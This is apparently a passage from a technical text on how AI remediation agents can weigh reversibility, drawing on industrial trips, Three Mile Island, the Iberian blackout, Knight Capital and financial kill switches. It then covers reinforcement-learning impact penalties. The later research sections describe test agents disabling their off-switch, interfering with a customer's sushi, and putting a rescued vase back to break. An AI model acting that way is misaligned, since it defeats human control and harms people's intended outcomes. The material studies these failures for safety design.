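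## Industrial control: safe states and emergency shutdowns

An operator can often restore a computer system from a saved copy, but cannot restore a chemical plant that way. The plant's temperatures, pressures and stocks of material keep changing after the agent acts, so by the time the agent returns a valve to its old position, the tank behind it may be empty or dangerously hot. Some failures also kill people or contaminate land. An agent in a plant must therefore sometimes choose a drastic action over a gentle one, and it needs to know how long it will be able to undo each action.

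### Trips that do not wait for a diagnosis

Engineers choose a safe state for each process in advance, a condition in which it cannot cause serious harm. For a furnace, this may mean a closed fuel valve. A hot chemical reactor may need its feed closed but its cooling fully open, so switching everything off is not always safe.

A safety instrumented system moves the plant to its safe state automatically. It consists of sensors, a logic unit and equipment such as shut-off valves. When a measurement crosses a set limit, the system acts at once, which engineers call a trip. High pressure could come from a blocked outlet, failed cooling or a runaway reaction, but closing the feed may help in all three cases, so the system can act without identifying the cause.

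IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires companies to work out how reliable each trip must be. For a trip the plant rarely needs, the lowest of the standard's four reliability levels allows up to one failure in ten demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The standard also requires enough separation from the ordinary control system that a fault there will not disable the trip.

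Suppose an emergency shutdown, or trip, costs $2 million in lost production and prevents an explosion that would cost $1 billion. Tripping is cheaper on average whenever the chance of an explosion is above 0.2%, so the company should accept up to 499 false trips for each explosion prevented. Trying the wrong fix first would cause so much extra damage here (*d* in the payments example) that a trial fix is rarely worth the risk.

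An emergency shutdown can still be slow to undo. When a nuclear reactor shuts down, iodine-135 in its fuel keeps decaying into xenon-135, which absorbs the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. A running reactor destroys much of this xenon. After shutdown that stops, and because the iodine (half-life about 6.6 hours) decays faster than the xenon (about 9.1 hours), xenon can build up for roughly ten hours before it declines. Depending on the state of the fuel, operators may be unable to restart the reactor for a day or more. The reactor also needs cooling while it is off, because radioactive decay produces about 6% of full power just after shutdown.

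A shutdown like this belongs in class R3 (hard to recover), where Waghmare and Sufi would require an agent to ask a person every time. Applying that rule to an emergency shutdown would be dangerous. The plant should shut down first, and people should then decide when to restart it.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds later. A relief valve had opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A control-room light showed that the valve's power was off, so the operators assumed it had closed.

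Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure. No instrument measured the water around the core, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, so they assumed that a high pressurizer level meant the core was covered. The level was rising, and they had been trained not to let the system fill completely. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, an operator switched one off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

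In fact the system was losing water. Steam bubbles soon began forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose as the reactor emptied. Other readings pointed to a leak, including the temperature of the pipe below the relief valve, which reached 285°F. One of the plant's procedures listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve, but the operators dismissed the reading because they were used to high temperatures from small leaks.

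Turning down the pumps was a small change that the operators could have reversed with a switch. For much of the first two hours, turning them back up would probably have kept the core covered. But by about 6 a.m., two hours after the accident began, some fuel rods had probably burst, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been uncovered. The operators could still turn the pumps back up, but adding water could no longer undo the damage.

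The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that even with a valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone. The automatic system had responded correctly, but the operators overrode it because they had misdiagnosed the problem.

A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators there also interrupted the emergency cooling, according to BTW Media, but then closed a backup valve, and the core survived. That reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power, so its operators had more time. Whether the same adjustment is harmless or disastrous can thus depend on how quickly conditions worsen.

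### Acting on symptoms

Before Three Mile Island, emergency procedures required operators to diagnose an accident before choosing which steps to follow. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that these procedures also gave little help when the prescribed equipment was broken. The industry then developed symptom-based procedures, in which operators check a few essential functions, such as whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core has enough cooling, and restore any that are failing.

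For example, a procedure may forbid operators from reducing emergency cooling unless the water is well below its boiling point at the current pressure. At Three Mile Island, the water reached its boiling point about a minute after the operators cut the flow. This rule would have required them to restore the flow, whatever they believed about the cause.

Symptoms can mislead too. The operators were already acting on a symptom, the pressurizer level, which was a poor guide to the danger. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* judged the new approach promising in theory but raised the concern that different accidents can produce the same symptoms. A remediation agent should therefore use symptoms to keep the plant safe, but look for the cause before attempting a lasting repair.

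### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, which affected more than 50 million people. Just before the blackout, grid operators had taken steps to correct a different problem. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found no single cause, but it includes the effects of those steps among the contributing factors. (ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators.)

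The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Producing it raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded power lines absorb more than they produce, and lightly loaded lines do the opposite. Operators can also lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

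In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power swung rhythmically between regions. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and the second from 12:19 to 12:22. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to damp the swings. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains why three of their measures raised the voltage:

- They reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines to strengthen the network. This left less current on each line, so the lines absorbed less reactive power.
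- They reduced exports to France, which lightened the load on lines across Spain.
- They disconnected some shunt reactors to correct low voltage during the swings.

Operators also switched a direct-current link with France to carry a fixed level of power. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, said this measure had been highly effective for many years.

ENTSO-E concluded that the measures damped the swings and raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. From 12:32 the voltage rose quickly. The times below come from ENTSO-E and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the full report.

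| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising as large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, disconnecting another 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
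| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Most renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated. When one disconnected, the grid lost that absorption, the voltage rose and more plants tripped. Disconnection was a safe state for each plant's equipment, but it endangered the wider grid.

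Some of these trips should not have happened. Investigators found that some protective equipment was set to trip at voltages below those the rules required, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. According to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts. Spain's upper limit was 435 kilovolts.

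Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short, also worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. It was triggered by falling frequency, but the underlying problem was high voltage. Bialek explains that disconnecting customers further reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage even more. A trip can work without a diagnosis during an emergency only because its designers correctly identified beforehand the danger it should respond to.

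### How much the damping measures mattered

Leaving the oscillations alone would have carried its own risks, and the evidence doesn't show that the operators should have done so. Simulations for the final report showed that larger reserves of voltage control could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica (2026) argues that the report attributes no cause of the blackout to the company. The panel did not set out to assign liability. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened an investigation into Red Eléctrica and several power companies.

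Accounts also differ on whether the damping worked. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) estimated that damping was close to zero in the periods it examined during the oscillations, and suggested that the measures treated symptoms without removing the cause. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for the review, and it relied on the panel's earlier factual report. But according to both accounts, the measures affected the voltage.

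EPRI's more useful point for a remediation agent is that operators can change a grid faster than software checks it for new risks. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. The software typically runs every five to 15 minutes, so its latest result may be out of date after several quick changes. Operators therefore usually pause between switching actions to see what each one does. A compulsory pause is more important for an AI agent, which could act much faster than people.

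### How long an action stays reversible

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Connecting the rest, some of which had been in use minutes earlier, would have lowered the voltage. But staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and Spain's grid lost step with Europe's only 22 seconds after the Granada trip, so there was no time to reverse the disconnections, although they were reversible in principle.

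An agent can calculate a deadline for each action. Let *T* be the time until the harm becomes permanent, *n* the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, and *u* the time the reversal takes to work. The agent must begin its review no later than

*T* − *n* − *u*

after the action. Suppose it reduces the cooling of a tank at 80°C, the contents then warm by 2°C a minute, and permanent damage starts at 120°C. *T* is 20 minutes. If restored cooling takes three minutes to stop the warming and the agent needs one minute to decide, it has 16 minutes before it must begin its review. If a person needs 15 minutes to notice and approve the reversal, the review must begin within two minutes. Many chemical reactions also speed up as they get hotter, so the real deadline could be earlier.

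The deadline for reversing an action also depends on the diagnosis. If Three Mile Island's system really had held too much water, reduced cooling would have done little harm for a long time, but because the system was leaking, the operators had less than two hours. An agent that is unsure of the cause should use the shortest deadline among the plausible causes, and treat the action as irreversible if it cannot estimate a deadline.

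These cases suggest four limits on an agent that can change plant controls:

- Protective trips should have their own sensors, logic and shut-off equipment. The agent may request a trip, but it should have no means of blocking, delaying or resetting one, or of changing its limit.
- The agent may change a set point, the target value that a controller maintains, only within a range and at a rate that engineers have approved.
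- Each change should expire after a fixed time unless the agent renews it using fresh measurements. A ten-minute limit at Three Mile Island would have restored full emergency cooling long before the core was uncovered.
- The agent should wait for the effect of one change before making another, and watch measurements other than the one it is trying to improve.

Returning to the old setting when a change expires isn't always safe. Automatically disconnecting the Spanish lines again might have revived the oscillations. Engineers should decide in advance which setting takes effect when each change expires, and it may differ from both the old setting and the agent's.

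### Official guidance and actual use

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can be unreliable and invent information.

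The voluntary guidance advises companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision. It also recommends defining a known good state, setting thresholds for handing control back to a system without AI, and keeping conventional automation or manual control available as a fallback. Before using the AI in a live plant, companies should test it elsewhere, eventually with real control hardware.

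Human approval suits slow adjustments better than emergencies. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The Spanish cascade was too fast for anyone to approve a response, and ENTSO-E's panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. Conventional automatic protection fits the guidance better for dangers this fast than a language model or a person who must approve each step.

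AI already controls some plant equipment. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that an AI system had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The system used reinforcement learning to control one process, and was not a language-model agent diagnosing faults and choosing repairs. CISA's list of established and potential AI uses includes small predictive models on local controllers, which can help balance loads or maintain a safe state. Language models typically work in business networks, on data exported from the plant.

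## Finance: halts, kill switches and cancelled transactions

Physical processes limit how long an agent has to undo an action in a chemical plant, while in finance the limits come from the law and from what other people do in the meantime. A bank can correct an account balance to the penny, but it can't undo the decisions people made while the balance was wrong.

| Action | Who can undo it | What may remain afterwards |
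|---|---|---|
| An order that nobody has filled | The firm that sent it | Trades by others who reacted to the order |
| A completed trade at an obviously wrong price | The exchange or a regulator, under set rules | Trades that others made because of that price |
| A payment that the bank has not yet sent | The bank | The harm from the delay |
| A settled transfer | Nobody, though the recipient can send the money back | Whatever the recipient did with the money |

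A firm that trades by mistake can't cancel the completed trade on its own. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lets designated officers review certain off-exchange trades. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, an officer may consider system malfunctions, recent news and how much the share price was already moving. Under the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, trading venues may cancel trades when their own systems malfunction. An agent should therefore rate a completed trade as R3 (hard to recover) at best.

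Settled transfers have stronger protection. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 stops the administrator of a bankrupt bank from undoing transfers that have entered a protected payment system. Without that protection, the administrator could take back money that other banks had already used to pay their own debts. If a firm pays the wrong supplier, the supplier can return the money in a new transfer, so the mistake may be compensable. But if a thief received the money and has withdrawn it, the firm has probably lost it for good.

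### Why cancelling a trade does not restore the past

When an exchange cancels a trade, it may only compensate for the trade rather than undo all its effects. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $10 during a crash and sells them at $18 a few minutes later, for a profit of $8,000. The exchange then cancels the purchase because the price was clearly wrong, but lets the sale stand. The trader now owes 1,000 shares, and if the price has reached $20, buying them turns the profit into a loss of $2,000.

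After the US market crash of 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from earlier ones, but let trades closer to the earlier prices stand. CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling or repricing such trades. Clear standards would help an agent predict which trades will stand, but wouldn't return anyone to their earlier position.

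### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a familiar repair made a software fault worse. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had been bought or sold, and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

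In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code replaced Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July, but they missed one of the eight, and nobody checked their work. Releasing the code in stages did not help to catch this mistake, because there were no live orders of the kind that would reveal it until the programme began on 1 August.

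When those orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Staff tried to find the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg then started on those too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC order does not give the time of the attempted repair, so it is unclear how much of the loss the repair caused.

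The incident also affected other traders, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some better. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the incident and the price moved by over 10%. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%.

### What the payments agent would have done

The agent in the payments example would probably have made the same mistake. It would have seen errors begin on the first day of a new programme, suspected the latest release and chosen a rollback, which is usually easy to do and to undo. It would have been right that the release was involved, but the errors came from one server that lacked the new code, so the agent needed to finish the installation.

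Knight could reinstall the code but could not take back the trades made in the meantime. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If a rollback takes two minutes, an agent should stop the router first, even if it is certain the rollback will work. Leaving the router on would cost about $20 million, while stopping it would lose only two minutes of customers' business. The case for stopping first is stronger if the rollback is the wrong fix. With orders spread evenly across the servers, removing the new code from the seven that had it would have made eight times as many orders go wrong.

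Stopping the router would also have helped regardless of the cause, as a safe state does in a plant. Staff could then have compared the software on the eight servers and found the one that differed, without losing money while they looked.

As with an emergency shutdown, the agent would not need to be sure that anything was wrong, because a needless stop would do far less harm than letting faulty orders continue. A stop would still force customers to wait or trade elsewhere, so an agent that knew which server was faulty should stop only that one.

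Knight had several signs that could have prompted it to stop trading. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted trades also collected in an account with a $2 million limit, which no software enforced. Knight's final positions totaled $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times that limit. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

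### A five-second pause

A halt can be short. During the crash of May 2010, the price of the E-mini, a widely traded future on the S&P 500 share index, fell steeply. One danger was a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

At 1:45 p.m. in Chicago, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, which gave buyers a chance to respond before the waiting sales went through. The price then recovered. The software could act without anyone identifying why the price was falling, and trading restarted without anyone having to decide that it was safe.

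CME Group credits the pause with starting the recovery, although it has an interest in defending its own safeguard and nobody can test what would have happened without it. *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*, from the futures industry association FIA, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

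A remediation agent could use a similar pause when a short delay would let other people or systems correct the problem. At Knight, a five-second pause would have achieved little because the router would have restarted with the same fault.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch cancels a firm's unfilled orders and often blocks new ones until someone turns trading back on. It does not reverse completed trades. When Knight stopped, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it would have to buy later. If the shares it held had then fallen by 1% and those it had sold short had risen by 1%, Knight would have lost another $66.5 million.

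A kill switch can also cancel orders that would have reduced a firm's risk. Suppose a firm buys $100 million of shares and plans to sell index futures of the same value to offset losses if the market falls. If the kill switch stops trading when the firm has sold only half the futures, $50 million of the shares is unhedged, and a 2% fall in the market costs the firm $1 million.

An agent that can stop trading needs a plan for the positions the firm still holds. Selling them at once limits how long the firm is exposed to losses, but large sales push the price down, and the firm can't take them back. Unless the danger is growing quickly, the agent should stop new orders itself and let a person decide how to close the positions.

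### What the US and EU rules require

Two sets of rules govern firms that trade by computer. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to US stock markets. The EU's equivalent for firms that use trading algorithms is Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), published as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

| Subject | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
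|---|---|---|
| Order limits | Reject orders above set credit or capital limits | Block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume |
| Repeated orders | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeats, until a designated person re-enables it |
| Kill switch | No explicit requirement | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
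| Open positions | No explicit requirement | Have arrangements for managing them |
| Monitoring | Send trade reports to surveillance staff immediately | Produce alerts within five seconds |
| Yearly review | The chief executive certifies the controls | Senior management approves a report on the systems |

The US rule was in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement case under it (SEC, 2013).

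Automatic limits matter more than alerts when a faulty system trades this fast. Knight's router averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second, so it would have made over 7,000 in the five seconds an alert might take to reach someone.

RTS 6 also makes it easier to stop trading than to change the software. A firm must be able to cancel its orders immediately, but a designated person must review any material change to the live trading system before the firm makes it. An agent that follows these rules would stop the orders and then ask for approval to roll back the release, which would have been the right sequence at Knight.

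*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains that a kill switch must allow a single decision to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them. It also suggests gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market. RTS 6 likewise requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

### Guidance on AI in trading

Neither RTS 6 nor the EU's main law on financial markets specifically addresses AI. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how the existing rules apply to it. The briefing is guidance for national regulators and does not bind firms.

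ESMA counts an order as algorithmic trading if software chooses its price, timing or size, even when a trader must authorise it. The algorithmic trading rules therefore apply to an agent that makes these choices, even if a person approves its orders. A firm that buys an algorithm from another company remains responsible for it, and should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders and can be overridden, from hard blocks, which traders cannot override on their own. Traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. Firms should add up the small orders an algorithm sends and compare the total with the original order. At Knight, this check could have stopped Power Peg soon after it filled the first customer's order.

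The briefing also warns that many small adjustments to an AI system can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should prompt a firm to consider new tests. A firm whose remediation agent often adjusts a trading system should therefore compare the current system with the last version it tested, as well as the version before the latest repair.

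The EU's AI Act currently leaves AI-based trading out of its high-risk category, which carries the strictest duties for permitted systems. The list of high-risk uses is subject to review every year.

### Holding a payment or closing an account

Banks face a similar choice when a payment looks fraudulent. They can send the payment, hold it while staff check, or close the customer's account. Suppose a bank's software flags 100 payments of $1,000 each, and five are fraudulent. A one-day hold costs a genuine customer $10 on average, while closing the account costs that customer $400 in missed bills and time spent opening another.

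- Sending all 100 payments loses $5,000 to fraud.
- Holding them costs the 95 genuine customers $950, if the checks find all five frauds.
- Closing all 100 accounts costs the genuine customers $38,000.

The hold is the best choice because it keeps the money recoverable while the bank learns more. The bank can still close an account once it has confirmed fraud. Closing all the accounts at once would be better only if each fraudulent account would otherwise lose more than $7,410 during the hold, and blocking all payments from the account would usually prevent such a loss.

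The hold is worth less if the checks are poor. In many scams, a criminal deceives the customer into making the payment, and the customer may insist that it is genuine when the bank calls. If the checks miss one of the five frauds, the cost of holding rises from $950 to $1,950.

Holding a payment also harms some customers far more than others. Most people barely notice a day's delay, but someone buying a house could lose the purchase. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks delay a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank must cover any interest or late fees that the delay causes, but those may be a small part of what the customer loses. An agent that holds payments should therefore ask when the money is due and send urgent cases to a person first.

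## Impact penalties from reinforcement learning

The limits described so far depend on people to rate actions, set thresholds and write rules in advance. Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups looked for a more general method, in which an agent would learn to avoid needless damage without a list of things to protect. They worked mostly in small simulated worlds, before language-model agents existed in their current form, and their methods are now mainly of historical interest. But their experiments showed several ways that preferring small or reversible changes can backfire during a repair.

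Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The designers choose what earns reward, and the agent has no incentive to protect anything they leave out.

Designers can reduce this problem by subtracting an impact penalty from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it in this general form:

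total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task and *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action. The baseline, *s*′, is a state to compare *s* with, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The deviation, *d*, measures how far *s* is from the baseline, and the designers choose the weight *β*.

A penalty on irreversible actions is more flexible than a ban. A kitchen robot that must never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. With a suitable penalty, the robot breaks the eggs because the omelette earns a large reward, but walks around a vase because smashing it would save only a few seconds.

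### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation measure asks whether the agent can still return to the baseline. This is too crude, because the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another 99. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability:

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

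*N* is the number of possible states, and the sum (Σ) runs over every state *x*. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*, *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it cannot. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. The maximum with 0 means the agent is penalized for losing access to states but not for gaining it.

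Suppose a service is either up or down, and its data are either present or deleted. The agent can start or stop the service and can delete the data, but cannot restore them. While the data are present, it can reach all four states. Deleting the data makes the two states with data unreachable, so deletion scores 2/4 = 0.5. Restarting the service scores 0 because all four states remain reachable.

*R* can also shrink with each step the agent needs, so that actions that take time to reverse are penalized too. If each step multiplies *R* by 0.99, the penalty is about 0.005 for switching the service on or off and still about 0.5 for losing the data.

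Now suppose the service is down and getting it running earns a reward of 1. A restart that works earns 1, while wiping the server earns 1 − 0.5*β*, so the agent prefers the restart. If only the wipe would work, the agent wipes the server when *β* is below 2 and leaves the service down when *β* is above 2.

Relative reachability only partly fixes the problem of the 99 vases. In an example with two vases, Krakovna and colleagues find that breaking one gives a penalty of 0.5. By the same arithmetic, breaking both gives 0.75, and losing *k* independent records gives 1 − (1/2)^*k*. The first lost payment record would therefore add 0.5 to the agent's penalty, and all the other records together would add less than another 0.5, because the formula counts every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

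### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. They give the agent a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. Its reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

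*R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could collect for extra goal *i* by taking action *a* and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The top of the fraction adds up how much the action changes these totals, and the bottom adjusts for their overall size. *λ* is the weight.

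The method relies on different goals having similar requirements. Breaking a factory machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers meant but failed to write down. The extra goals can therefore be chosen at random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough in one of their tests.

The formula uses absolute values, so it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. This is awkward for a remediation agent, whose job is to restore abilities. In the four-state example, suppose the data will be lost within a minute unless the agent saves them. Doing nothing would leave two states reachable, and saving the data would leave all four reachable. A penalty on any change in reachability would therefore be 0.5 for saving the data, the same as for destroying sound data. Restoring a service that is down also incurs a penalty, which is small if the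 agent could restore it just as easily later and large if this is its last chance.

Penalizing only losses of ability removes this problem, but Turner and colleagues had a reason to penalize gains too. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing afterwards, so disabling its off-switch counts as a large gain in ability, which a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage. For a remediation agent, it seems safer to penalize only losses and deny the agent access to its own off-switch.

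### Which baseline to use in a repair

The choice of baseline can matter even more than the choice of measure. One option is the starting state, which is the system's state when the agent began work. If a fault then destroys the data before the agent can act, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 at every later step for damage the fault did. The agent also gains by preventing irreversible changes that other people want, such as deleting an account at a customer's request. Researchers call this behavior interference.

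Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a tiny simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only had to cross the room. They scored its behaviour from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible), averaging over 20 runs. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent penalised using relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0, because it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

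Another option is the inaction baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had never done anything. The agent then isn't penalized for the fault's damage, but it may also destroy, without penalty, whatever the fault would have destroyed. If the fault will erase the data within a minute, an agent that could save them but wipes the disk instead receives no penalty once that minute has passed.

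An inaction baseline can also give the agent a reason to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose the agent saves the data and collects its reward. Under a penalty on any change, it then loses 0.5 at every step, because the data would have been lost if it had done nothing, and it can end the penalty by deleting them. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With an inaction baseline and a measure that also penalized reversible changes, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to fall and break.

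In both tests, a badly chosen baseline made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty at all.

The stepwise inaction baseline addresses this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, so the agent is penalized once for each action. Deleting the rescued data now incurs a penalty of 0.5, because one step of inaction would have left the data intact. For effects that appear later, such as a clean-up job set to delete the backups at midnight, the agent must simulate the futures with and without the action and compare them.

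With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both came close to the best score in the sushi and vase tests, and in a third test where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. But Krakovna and colleagues chose *β* separately for each test, trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers truly wanted. Designers of a real agent have no such measure, which is why they want a penalty.

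Under the stepwise baseline, the agent still receives no penalty for damage that would also follow from inaction. This gap matters more for a remediation agent than for a household robot, because the remediation agent works on systems that are already failing.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions of the penalty in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid a different behavior in each: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

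| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility preservation, stepwise baseline, with simulated futures | None |
| The same without simulated futures | Off-switch |
| The same with a starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| The same with an inaction baseline | Vase |
| The same, charging only for losses | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |

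Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains in reachability as well as losses. The results are therefore better evidence about these two choices than about whether an agent should count states or goals. Each test lasted at most 20 steps and had one known side effect to avoid.

### A larger test: SafeLife

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. A service with 20 on-off settings has about a million states and a trillion pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper argues that both penalties need more research before anyone can use them in large, changing worlds.

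*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then scaled up attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measured how much it had disturbed the green cells, compared with how they would have developed on their own. The researchers used just one extra goal instead of many, taken from a small neural network trained on what the agent saw while moving at random.

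| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

With a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, the agent protected green cells at least as well in the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, but it earned less reward. In the task where new cells appeared, it usually earned no reward. That task most resembles a live service, where customers keep changing the data during a repair.

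Even so, SafeLife is far simpler than a live service, and the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. Training on more levels tended to increase side effects. When the penalty was weighted too heavily, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also did not prevent serious mistakes during training.

### Learning which actions can be undone

Some researchers instead had the agent learn from experience which of its actions it could undo. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to return everything to its starting position. Before each action, the agent estimated how well the return would go afterwards. If the estimate was too low, it cancelled the action and began the return. When a successful return earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, the agent is estimating the probability that the return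 will succeed.

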